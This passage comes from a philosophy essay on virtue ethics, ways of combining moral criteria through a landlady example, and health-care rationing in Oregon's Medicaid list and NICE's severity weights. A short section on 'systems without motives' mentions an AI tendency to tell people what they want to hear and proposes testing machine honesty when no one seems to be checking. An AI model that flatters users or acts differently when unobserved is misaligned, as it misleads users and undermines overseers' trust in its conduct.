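Hursthouse argues that every virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "be honest" or "do not be cruel". These rules give content to the advice to do what a virtuous person would do, which may otherwise sound like telling an investor to buy whatever a good investor would buy. A student choosing between music and engineering can ask whether one choice would be cowardly or ungrateful, without having to imagine what Socrates would study. We have many words for vices, and a person who avoids being feckless, vindictive, grasping and disloyal has already ruled out many actions.

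Applying these rules takes judgement, and Hursthouse thinks it should. She rejects the demand that any clever adolescent should be able to apply a moral theory, because there are young geniuses in mathematics but hardly any in ethics. That is a reasonable answer for a person trying to live well, but it is less help to a patient who wants to challenge a hospital's decision, because the hospital can always say that its doctors used good judgement. People who hold power over others may need rules that outsiders can check, even if the rules are cruder than a wise person's judgement.

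Critics charge that virtue ethics is circular because it defines a right act as what a virtuous person does, and a virtuous person as someone who does right acts. Hursthouse avoids this by defining the virtues as traits that people need in order to live well. But virtue ethicists usually believe that acting virtuously is part of living well, so this definition may still be circular. They reply that facts about human beings limit what can count as a good life. For instance, we are social animals, so a life without trust is bad for us, much as isolation is bad for an elephant. Such facts may show that we need some kind of honesty and loyalty, but they probably don't show how honest to be with a dying friend.

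The *situationist* challenge to virtue ethics comes from psychology. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. About 63% of the students who had time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made little difference. The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used results like these to argue that people don't have the stable traits that virtue ethics needs.

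The study had only 40 participants, and watching someone hurry past once does not reveal his reasons or how he behaves in the rest of his life. Virtue ethicists add that full virtue is rare, so they would expect many people to fail. The philosopher Robert Adams suggested that virtues can be real even if they are "frail and fragmentary". These replies defend virtue ethics, but if virtue is so rare or frail, relying on character alone is risky. A hospital that wants compassionate nurses should probably choose them carefully and also give them enough time.

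### Systems without motives

On Driver's account, motives are no obstacle in principle. If "character" covers any stable disposition, a hospital or a machine could have a virtue just by reliably doing good.

Foot required more of a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought it must be a disposition of the will, benefit people, and correct a tendency that makes it hard for human beings to act well, as courage corrects fear. A machine that feels no fear doesn't need courage, and if it wants nothing, it has no will to be good or bad. It may still have dangerous tendencies that need correcting, such as telling people what they want to hear, but a mechanism that corrects them is not necessarily a virtue, just as a thermostat is not virtuous because it corrects the temperature.

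Institutions are harder to classify because they contain people who have motives. Two hospitals might both tell patients about surgical errors, one because its lawyers think openness prevents lawsuits and the other because its staff believe patients are entitled to the truth. If lawsuits became cheaper to fight, the first hospital would have a reason to stop. The second could keep its policy as long as it hired, trained and promoted people who shared that belief. It seems fair to call the second hospital honest, though its honesty depends on that of its staff.

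Some developers now write descriptions of the character they want an AI to have. A machine might imitate an honest person by citing the same reasons and refusing to tell the same lies. We could test how far the imitation goes by observing the machine when honesty puts it at a disadvantage, when it has no sign that anyone is checking, and when the case is unlike any it was trained on. Staying honest in these cases would be good evidence of a stable disposition, but would not show that the machine cared about the truth.

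Hursthouse defines an act as right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it, whether or not the agent cares. A system without motives could therefore act rightly and still have no virtues. That may be enough for someone who needs an accurate diagnosis, but not for Lisa, who wanted Helen to have helped her out of affection.

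## Whether the criteria can be combined

Someone who accepts several of these criticisms might want to correct people's satisfaction, favour the worse off, respect rights and be a decent person, all at once. But a list of good criteria doesn't settle what to choose when two of them support different options. This conflict can't arise for an agent with a single objective.

### Four plans for three tenants

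Suppose a landlady has money for one improvement to the house where Ann, Ben and Cara live, and that satisfaction means fulfilled preference.

- Plan A buys an air purifier that all three tenants believe will cure their hay fever. It won't, although nobody has lied to them. If they knew this, they would value the fresher air about half as much.
- Plan B builds a roof terrace, with a staircase through Cara's flat that she has refused to allow.
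- Plan C soundproofs the room where Ann plays the drums, which also gives Ben some peace.
- Plan D repairs the heating.

| Plan | Ann, Ben, Cara | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as the tenants see it | 10, 10, 7 | 27 | 8.97 |
| A, corrected | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | 6.47 |
| B | 12, 12, 1 | 25 | 7.93 |
| C | 16, 5, 1 | 22 | 7.24 |
| D | 7, 7, 6 | 20 | 7.74 |

If the landlady adds up satisfaction as it stands, she chooses A. If she filters out the mistake about hay fever, A falls to 14 and she chooses B. If she also treats Cara's right to decide who enters her home as a constraint, she has to give up B and chooses C. Finally, if she gives priority to the worse off by adding square roots, she chooses D.

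She needs all three layers to reach D. Without the filter, she would go back to the purifier, which scores 8.97. Without the constraint, she would build the terrace, and without the priority weight, she would soundproof Ann's room. But this depends on the numbers. With the steeper weight, −1 divided by each person's satisfaction, she would choose D with or without the constraint.

The filter raises corrected satisfaction from 14 to 25. The constraint then lowers it to 22, and the priority weight lowers it to 20. Even with all three layers, the tenants end up 6 units better off than they would be with the purifier. The filter appears to lower the total only because the original figure of 27 overstated their satisfaction.

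How much a layer reduces total satisfaction also depends on when we add it. If the landlady adds the priority weight before the constraint, she still chooses B, so the total doesn't change. Adding the constraint then moves her from B to D and reduces the total by 5 units. The two layers together reduce it by 5 units in either order, but there is no single answer to how much of that reduction is due to Cara's right.

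The three layers are compatible because they have different functions. The filter corrects the satisfaction figures, the constraint rules out some plans, and the weight ranks the rest.

### What the table leaves out

A landlady who cared about Cara might ask why she had refused. Suppose Cara doesn't want strangers in her home but wouldn't mind an outside staircase. This costs more, so the terrace would be smaller, and the three tenants' levels would be 11, 11 and 4. The new plan, E, has a corrected total of 26 and a square-root score of 8.63, and it violates nobody's rights. It beats D on every layer, but filtering and weighting the existing plans would not have produced it.

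Somebody also has to notice that the tenants are wrong about the purifier and that the staircase raises a question of rights. A landlady who badly wanted a terrace could call Cara's refusal a mere preference and choose B while claiming to apply every layer. So honesty and fairness affect the entries in the table as well as the choice between them.

The table also doesn't record motives, so it would be the same whether a landlady repairs the heating because Cara is cold or because she wants to raise everyone's rent.

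### Votes, scores and fixed orders

The landlady might instead rank all the plans by each criterion and go with the majority. Suppose she uses three criteria. The first is the corrected total. The second is the level of the worst-off person, with ties broken by the next worst-off. The third places plans that respect everybody's rights above those that don't, and ranks the plans within each group by total.

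| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Corrected total | B, C, D, A |
| Worst-off person | D, A, B, C |
| Rights, then total | C, D, A, B |

Two of the three criteria favour B over C, two favour C over D, and two favour D over B. All three favour D over A. So whichever plan she chooses, a majority of her criteria favour another. Combining the criteria by majority produces this circle even though each one ranks the plans consistently. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of circle in elections.

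A *weighted sum* avoids circles by turning every consideration into points. The landlady could subtract a penalty from B's total for violating Cara's right. A penalty of 2 would leave B ahead of C, by 23 to 22, while a penalty of 4 would put B behind. But if the terrace also gave 30 neighbours 1 unit each, B would stay ahead even with a penalty of 4. A fixed penalty therefore works like a constraint with a threshold, and the landlady still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

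Adding everything up also hides a difference between two kinds of tie. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges decisions by several weighted priorities. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. No priority gives her much reason to save either, so she is indifferent. If the trolley will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers, she has very strong reasons to save each and may be unable to decide. The net score could be close to zero in both cases.

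Flanigan and Si therefore keep a separate tally of the reasons on each side. If both tallies are low, the person is indifferent, but if both are high and nearly equal, she is in conflict. In their simulations, a system that let people report indecision could learn their priorities from considerably fewer questions. They also point out that some priorities apply to a whole pattern of decisions. The landlady can't tell just by comparing today's plans whether soundproofing Ann's room is fair to Cara, because the answer may depend on who benefited from the last five improvements.

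With *lexical priority*, a lower criterion decides only between options that tie on the higher one. If the landlady puts rights first, A, C and D tie because none of them violates a right, and she can use the priority weight to choose D. This works because a plan either violates a right or doesn't. If she instead asked which plan carried the smallest risk of violating a right, the plans would hardly ever tie. She would have to leave the heating broken if repairing it added a one-in-a-million risk that a plumber would enter Cara's flat without permission.

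When every option violates a right, a strict constraint would leave the landlady with no permissible option, whereas a lexical order lets her choose the option with the fewest violations. But if she counts other people's violations as well as her own, she has adopted the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected.

### The price of a constraint

If the landlady maximises the corrected total while respecting Cara's right, the total is 3 units lower than it would otherwise be, so she is acting as if the right were worth at least 3 units. In economics, a constraint's *shadow price* is the amount the objective would rise if the constraint were relaxed. Here it is 3 units, and it would rise to 33 if 30 neighbours would also enjoy the terrace, although Cara's right would be the same. The landlady respects the right however high the shadow price rises, whereas with a weighted sum she would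 fix the right's value in advance and let her decision depend on the total.

Knowing how much the constraint reduces total satisfaction doesn't commit her to accepting a loss of any size. She may learn that the loss is 33 units and still think it would be wrong to build the staircase. But if she has a threshold in mind, she can see how close the loss is to it.

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) identify a weakness of constraints, which rule out some options but give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. A developer who wants profit and must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will often include only that number. Similarly, a satisfaction maximiser who may not enter Cara's flat without permission might ask her every morning until she gives in.

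It therefore matters which value we make the objective and which the constraint. In another of their examples, a city can let private companies run its transport for profit if they provide an agreed level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or it can have a public agency provide as much access as its budget allows. Access and cost matter in both arrangements, but poor neighbourhoods may get very different services. Turning a value into an objective can also go wrong. Laufer and colleagues note that if safety were really a car company's only goal, its cars would never move.

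### Ross's list of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought we have several basic duties and no formula for combining them. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, observed that utilitarians who aim at pleasure rely on two claims: that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that whatever produces the most good is right. They had mostly defended the first. Ross attacked the second, because if it is false, utilitarianism fails no matter what is good.

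The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the *prima facie duty* the most innovative part of Ross's theory. Such a duty settles what we should do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, his list includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs we have done and repaying people who have helped us. Ross also listed justice, helping others, improving ourselves and not harming anyone, and did not claim the list was complete.

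Some of these duties depend on facts that the landlady's table doesn't contain. If Cara once nursed her through an illness, she owes Cara gratitude, which is a reason to favour the heating. If the landlady ruined Ann's last practice room with a careless repair, she has a reason to make up for it by soundproofing this one. Ross would expect her to consider all such reasons together and judge which was weightiest in this case.

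An outweighed duty doesn't disappear. Suppose a landlady has promised to mend Ben's window, but has to spend the money on a burst pipe. She is right to deal with the pipe first, but she still has a duty to apologise to Ben and to mend his window when she can afford it. A landlady who simply picked the option with the highest score would have neither duty unless she added it to her calculations.

Two thoughtful people may weigh the same duties differently, and Ross gives them no way to find out who is right. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) raise this objection to a Ross-inspired computer program that derived principles from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They argue that experts often disagree and that irrelevant details can influence moral intuitions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check a decision from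 outside. But a formula with weights doesn't avoid it, because people have to choose the weights and may disagree about them too.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

Ross believed that all the duties he listed were genuine. The landlady might instead believe that only one moral theory is correct, without knowing which. She could follow the theory she finds most likely, but if she gave one theory a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each, she would be following a theory she considered probably false.

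She could also multiply the value each theory gives a plan by the theory's probability and add up the results. But this needs an exchange rate between the theories' scales, which the theories don't provide. For example, neither utilitarianism nor a rights theory specifies how many units of satisfaction are as important as one rights violation.

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which moral theories have delegates, and he called the idea "a kind of metaphor" that was not yet fully worked out. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true, and the delegates can make deals before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 25% of the votes has a 25% chance of winning.

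Suppose the landlady gives 25% of the seats to a theory that cares only about the corrected total and 25% to one that cares only about the worst-off person. The other 50% go to a theory that forbids violating rights and is indifferent between plans that don't. If plan E is not available, the total's delegates vote for B and the worst-off person's delegates vote for D. If the rights delegates also vote for D, it has a 75% chance of winning, and the expected total is

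(0.25 × 25) + (0.75 × 20) = 21.25

The total's delegates can then offer to drop B if the rights delegates will join them in voting for C. The expected total would rise to

(0.75 × 22) + (0.25 × 20) = 21.5

Both groups gain from this deal, because it also removes any chance of violating Cara's right. The worst-off person's delegates lose, since the chance of D falls from 75% to 25%. They might try to win support by offering help with a later decision.

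Under ordinary majority voting, D would already have 75% of the votes, and the total's delegates would have nothing to offer. So the landlady needs to choose a voting rule as well as her probabilities. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) replaces the vote with a formula from bargaining theory. Roughly, the formula multiplies together each theory's gain over having no agreement, with more weight for likelier theories, and selects the agreement with the largest product. Doubling all of one theory's numbers multiplies every product by the same amount, which doesn't change which agreement is selected, so the method needs no exchange rate. It still requires an assumption about what would happen if the delegates failed to agree.

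### Rewriting a constraint as a value

Some philosophers think we don't need separate layers, because we can rewrite any constraint as something to maximise. They call this *consequentialising* a theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes the instruction to treat one's own lies as infinitely bad. The landlady could likewise rank every outcome in which she violates a right below every outcome in which she doesn't. B would then come last, and she could simply choose the best outcome.

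The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general way to restate a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. We find out which acts the theory permits, then rank their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. Some philosophers do this because they find it compelling that we should always bring about the outcome we have most reason to prefer. Others want to show that the dispute is only about notation, like giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar, who defends constraints, does it so that he can use decision theory to work out what his theory implies when we don't know all the facts.

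The recipe does not always work. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism as the view that a single ranking of outcomes determines what is right for everybody. He proves that a theory can take this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: if an option is right for one person, it would also be right for anyone else choosing from the same options.
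- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always right.
- *Dominance*: if X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y is never right in any other choice that includes X.

Nozick's constraints fail the first condition. Suppose the landlady violates a tenant's right in one world and her brother violates none, while in another world he violates a tenant's right and she violates none. If each could choose between these worlds, she would have to choose the second and he would have to choose the first, but no single ranking can put each world above the other. An absolute ban fails the second condition if every available option breaks it.

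A theory can fail the third criterion, dominance, by accepting less than the best option. Brown describes a utilitarian who accepts any option with at least 80% of the largest total. Of the landlady's first four plans, B has the largest corrected total, 25, so C and D are both acceptable, with 22 and 20. If we add plan E, with 26, the minimum rises to 20.8. C is still right but D is now wrong, so whether D is acceptable alongside C depends on whether E is available. Limited aggregation, the view that only sufficiently serious claims can be added up against a larger one, also violates dominance, because adding the option of saving a life can change whether we should save the arms or the legs.

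Consequentialisers can answer the first problem by giving each person a separate ranking. The landlady would rank her own violations as worse than her brother's, and he would do the reverse. Brown replies that there is then no single good that everybody should maximise. To handle dilemmas, some philosophers have proposed circular rankings, in which every option is worse than some other. Others say that a theory with dilemmas is not plausible enough to be worth rewriting in consequentialist terms. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist consequentialising.

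Even a successful rewrite may not explain why an act is wrong. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. Similarly, the landlady ranks B last only because she has already decided that she may not enter Cara's flat. Some consequentialisers reply that her duty to respect Cara gives her a reason to prefer outcomes in which she does so, and that this preference makes using the staircase wrong. But the same method also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure.

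Rewriting also doesn't make the satisfaction maximiser right. A landlady who ranks B last may be maximising something, but it isn't satisfaction, because B has the largest corrected total of the first four plans.

### Three tests for an action

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a way to build ethical principles into machines, with maximising utility as one of three necessary conditions. The conditions apply to an *action plan*, which is an act together with the agent's reasons for it.

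The first test is *generalisation*. The agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while those reasons still applied. Suppose I steal a watch because I want one and can get away with it. If everybody did this, shops would improve their security and I could no longer get away with it, so my plan fails the test. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner also fails, because if every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens.

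The second test, *autonomy*, is that an agent's plan must not conflict with somebody else's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. Suppose a woman steps into the road to catch a bus and I pull her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen. I have used force, but she planned to cross only if no car was coming, so my action doesn't conflict with her plan.

The third test, *utility*, requires the act to produce at least as much utility as any available alternative that passes the first two. Observation helps with all three tests. For example, we can ask shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft, but their answers don't explain why the generalisation test matters.

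In the landlady's case, the staircase conflicts with Cara's plans for her own home, so B fails the autonomy test. If A, C and D pass the first two tests, the landlady should choose C because it has the most corrected satisfaction. Kim and his colleagues use a simple sum for convenience but mention that one could favour the worst off instead, in which case she would choose D. They don't defend the three principles or claim that there are no others.

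The order of the tests can produce odd results. Kim and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car with another car close behind. If the driver brakes, the car behind may crash into him. They conclude that he must brake, because he can rationally believe that the other driver might avoid injury, even if this is improbable, whereas failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. The utility test is never applied, so by the same reasoning he should brake even if the vehicle behind were a full minibus that was almost certain to crash.

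The autonomy test has a deeper problem. Kim and his colleagues say that interfering with an unethical plan does not violate anyone's autonomy, and they count a plan as unethical if it fails the utility test. But the total would be 25 if Cara allowed the staircase, and it will be 22 at most if she refuses. Read literally, the scheme makes her refusal unethical and allows the landlady to ignore it. Thomson's surgeon could say the same about the healthy young man who refuses to give up his organs. Kim and his colleagues could reply that people have no duty to maximise utility with their own homes and bodies. That would protect Cara, but it is a claim about rights that the three tests don't include.

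### Who decides the order

The landlady can't work out which should come first from the ideas of a filter, a priority weight and a constraint alone. She could choose whichever order would produce the most satisfaction in the long run, as a rule utilitarian might. This would settle every conflict, but total satisfaction would again be her only criterion of rightness. Any other principle that settled every conflict, such as respect for persons, would likewise become her only criterion.

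She could instead compare possible orders with her judgements about particular cases, and revise both until they fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. She might put constraints above the total because she is sure that the surgeon should not operate, then add a threshold because she is equally sure that we should not let a million people die to avoid harming one. The order's fit with her other beliefs then supports it, so it doesn't need a further principle above it. But someone who starts with different convictions may arrive at a different order, and Greene and Singer would warn her that some of her convictions are unreliable.

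Defenders of the single sum rely on what seems plausible when they accept Harsanyi's axioms and give everyone equal weight, so they can't fairly object that an order justified the same way lacks a foundation. The sum does need fewer basic assumptions and leaves fewer conflicts to settle, which makes it easier to apply. But that doesn't show that Cara's refusal matters only through its effect on the total.

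Somebody has to decide, and the landlady is a poor choice if she could charge more rent for a house with a terrace. The tenants could vote, but Ann and Ben would outvote Cara. An independent housing tribunal that had published its order of priorities in advance could better protect her. Cara could read the reasons for its ruling and appeal, though the ruling would not prove that the order was correct.

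## Evidence from health-care priority setting

Health officials face the landlady's problem on a larger scale, because no budget covers every treatment that would help somebody. Two public systems have tried to solve it by maximising a total. Oregon did so in 1990 for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and England does something similar when deciding which new medicines to pay for. Both added other criteria, so we can look at what those criteria changed and who gained or lost.

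### A year of life in full health

Both systems count benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Two years at a score of 0.5 therefore count as much as one healthy year. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* gives the example of people who on average spend 65.2 years in good health, 4.5 years with a disability and 1.9 years ill in bed. If a year with the disability scores 0.59 and a year in bed scores 0.34, the average person's QALYs are

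65.2 + (4.5 × 0.59) + (1.9 × 0.34) = 68.5

from a life of 71.6 years.

Researchers get the scores by asking people how bad they think various conditions are. They can ask for a number between 0 and 100, or how many years of life someone would give up to be healthy. They can also use a *standard gamble*, as with Ann's gardening job earlier, and ask how large a risk of death someone would accept for a cure.

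Maximising quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) differs somewhat from maximising satisfaction. Health is only part of what makes a life go well, and the people who rate quality of life with a condition have often never had it. But both approaches add up benefits regardless of who gets them, and most critics of maximising total satisfaction object to this.

### Tooth caps and appendicitis

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, and a seven-year-old boy who needed a bone marrow transplant died later that year. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes the response of John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate. He wanted Medicaid to cover everyone below the poverty line and to save money by dropping the least useful treatments. A 1989 law created a commission to rank treatments, and the legislature would then decide how far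 down the list the state could afford to pay.

The commission first ranked each treatment by its cost per QALY:

cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

To find the net benefit, doctors estimated how likely patients were to be healthy, ill in various ways or dead after five years, with and without the treatment. The commission then scored the illnesses using a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024) reprints a worked example from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Doctors expected 91% of children who had surgery for chronic ear inflammation to be in perfect health five years later, compared with 50% of untreated children. With the other outcomes included, the net benefit was 0.241. The operation cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so each QALY cost about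 $90.

The best-known comparison from the 1990 list is between capping a tooth and removing an inflamed appendix. The physician David Hadorn published the figures in 1991.

| | Tooth cap | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs per patient | 0.32 | 46.6 |
| Cost per patient | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Cost per QALY | about $119 | about $123 |

Tooth capping ranked slightly above appendectomy because, for the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap 150 teeth and gain 48 QALYs instead of 46.6. But only the appendectomy can save a life, and a supporter of limited aggregation would say that the dental patients' claims are too small to count against that. Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room also sets small benefits to many people against serious harm to one.

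Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, write that the list might have covered tooth caps but not surgery for appendicitis. That could have happened only if the legislature had drawn the coverage line in the narrow gap between the two. Even apart from this example, the ranking conflicted with the judgement of every commission member, according to DiPrete and Coffman in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. The problem, they write, was that it placed cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones.

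### The rule of rescue

Hadorn argued that better data would not have saved the list, because cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*. The ethicist Albert Jonsen introduced this phrase in 1986 for the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death, even at great expense. Someone who accepts the rule will want to fund the appendectomy before tooth capping, even if the same money could cap many people's teeth.

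A QALY maximiser can reply that we feel this duty only towards people we can picture. If Oregon spends a large sum on one dramatic rescue, other patients whom nobody can identify may die because it did not spend the money on prenatal care or prevention.

Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, looked for a psychological explanation of why people dislike cost-effectiveness rankings. They asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments while taking cost into account, then showed each person a priority list built from their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change the list, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or highly beneficial. These tendencies were weak, with correlations of about 0.1, but Baron and Ubel concluded that people weigh costs when they rate treatments and then attend mainly to benefits when they look at a finished list. If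 so, a person's dislike of a cost-effectiveness ranking is not clear evidence that they reject the values behind it.

Baron and Ubel also suspected that people exaggerate minor problems when using a rating scale. In an earlier study, people gave a harmless cyst on the hand an average score of 92 out of 100. Taken literally, this means that curing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life. Such errors matter a great deal in Oregon's formula. If the true benefit of a tooth cap were 0.02 instead of 0.08, a QALY from tooth caps would cost about $476, nearly four times as much as one from appendectomies.

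### Ranking by category

The Oregon Health Services Commission gave up the formula, calling a straight cost-benefit measure "not sufficient" in *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). Instead, the commissioners first sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories using the values people had expressed at public meetings. They then ranked the treatments within each category by net benefit, and finally went through the list and moved items by hand.

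Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, so an appendectomy would no longer compete with a tooth cap. Maternity care came second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. This is close to lexical priority, since benefit decides only between treatments in the same category. But the commissioners overrode the order so often that net benefit had little influence on the final list. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports hand adjustments in over 70% of cases under this older method. In practice, the commission did what Ross recommended and judged which consideration mattered most in each case.

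In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (1996), Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely, −1 that one reverses the other, and about 0 that they are unrelated. Their comparison casts doubt on the conclusion people often draw from this history, that Oregon tried maximising and found the results morally unacceptable.

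The 1990 list was a poor test of maximising, because it was supposed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness but had almost no relation to economists' published findings. The next list had a correlation of +0.39 with those findings, although the commission had by then abandoned the formula. The commissioners' judgement may have corrected mistakes in their data, in which case adding other criteria brought Oregon closer to maximising QALYs. Published studies also contain errors, and no one has estimated the cost-effectiveness of every treatment, so the comparison cannot show how much of the failure was due to bad data.

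Better data would not remove the moral disagreement. Even with perfect figures, the total benefit of enough cheap dental work can equal the benefit of saving one life, and Hadorn would still object to treating the two as equivalent.

### Disability and the federal rejection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid benefits, and on 3 August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. His department found considerable evidence that Oregon had based the list largely on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, which conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

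The department objected to the telephone survey because people without a disability tend to underrate life with one. The commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did. The department also objected to the value the commissioners placed on restoring health and independence. Its other objection was that liver transplants were on line 366 for most patients with cirrhosis but on line 690, below the cut-off, for patients whose cirrhosis came from alcohol. It could find no medical reason for the difference.

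Using patients' own scores would answer only part of this complaint. Suppose the public scores life in a wheelchair at 0.5, while wheelchair users score it at 0.8. An operation that gives someone ten more years in a wheelchair gains 5 QALYs on the public's score and 8 on the users'. But a cure that lets a wheelchair user walk for ten years gains 5 QALYs on the public's score and only 2 on the users'. The higher score strengthens disabled people's claim to life-saving treatment but weakens their claim to treatment for the disability. An operation that gives someone ten more years in full health gains 10 QALYs on either score, so it still ranks above one that gives ten more years in a wheelchair.

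A state could avoid this last result by forbidding officials to rank a life-saving treatment lower because it leaves the patient disabled. The 1991 categories instead put treatments that lead to full recovery first.

The commission removed the survey data and made a new ranking. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ranked almost the same as before. The survey may never have mattered much for most treatments. When Oregon replaced every survey score with 0.5, more than 120 of the 709 services moved at least 30 places, but over 80% moved less. But one service moved 161 places, so the survey could matter a great deal to particular patients. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the state, say that losing this information forced the commissioners to rely more on their own judgement. A rule against biased scores therefore made the ranking harder for an outsider to check.

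### The list in use and under threat

According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*, the federal government approved the plan on 19 March 1993. The plan began the following February and soon added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. Between 1991 and 1995, the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14% to 12%, while the national share rose from 14% to 15%.

The list probably contributed little to this. Treatments below the line accounted for only about 10% of medical spending, and 87% of members belonged to managed-care plans, whose medical directors often approved those treatments anyway. Some doctors also gave patients a diagnosis above the line when their illness was below it. Perry and Hotze mention critics who attributed more of it to managed care and a cigarette tax. They also report that after Oregon introduced higher premiums and other charges in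 2003, membership of the programme for newly eligible people fell from 104,000 to 49,000. Whether people could afford to join seems to have mattered more than the order of the treatments.

In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, but a very different one. The commission scores each treatment's effects on healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, and adds these into an impact score. It then multiplies the impact score by the treatment's effectiveness, by how often patients need it and by a weight for its category, such as 75 for managing chronic disease and 5 for conditions that clear up by themselves. It uses cost only to break ties. A chronic disease treatment with an impact score of 12 and an effectiveness of 4, which every patient needs, would score 75 × 12 × 4 = 3,600.

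The commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5% of lines by hand under this method. The formula matches their judgement much better than before, but they chose the weights themselves, so the closer match is not evidence that patients are healthier.

In 2024 Oregon passed SB1508, which Terdal had supported and which stops the state from using QALYs and similar general measures of quality of life to rank treatments. Under its current agreement with the federal government, Oregon has also been preparing to replace the list itself with ordinary Medicaid benefit rules in January 2027. COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) quotes supporters of the list who fear that politicians will make the decisions instead of doctors. COHO has an interest in the outcome because it represents organisations that run Medicaid care in Oregon, but patients would also lose a public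 ranking that they could read and challenge.

### Severity weights in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for. For many years it usually approved medicines that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE needs a limit because money spent on a new medicine is not available for other patients.

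Since 2022, NICE has multiplied the QALYs a medicine provides by a *severity weight*. The weight depends on how many QALYs patients would lose to their illness under existing treatment, compared with healthy people of the same age and sex.

| Severity weight | QALYs lost | Share of remaining QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to just under 18 | 85% to just under 95% |
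| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

If the two columns give different weights, NICE uses the higher. Suppose a healthy woman of 30 could expect 45 more QALYs, but an illness reduces this to 25. She loses 20, so her treatment gets a weight of 1.7. Suppose a man of 75 could have expected 8 QALYs but now expects 1. He loses only 7, but that is 87.5% of the QALYs he could have expected, so his treatment gets a weight of 1.2.

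A prioritarian might find this odd, because a QALY for the woman counts for more even though the man has far less to look forward to. NICE gives priority to people who lose a lot compared with others of their age, and they are not necessarily the people with the lowest satisfaction. One can defend this by saying that the man has already had 75 years, but that defence depends on comparing whole lives rather than how badly off people are now.

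The steps between the weights can also decide whether a medicine is approved. With a limit of £30,000, a medicine that costs £48,000 per QALY passes at a weight of 1.7, because each weighted QALY costs about £28,000. At a weight of 1.2, each weighted QALY costs £40,000 and the medicine fails. A patient group that loses 17.9 QALYs may therefore go without a medicine that NICE would have approved if the group had lost 18.

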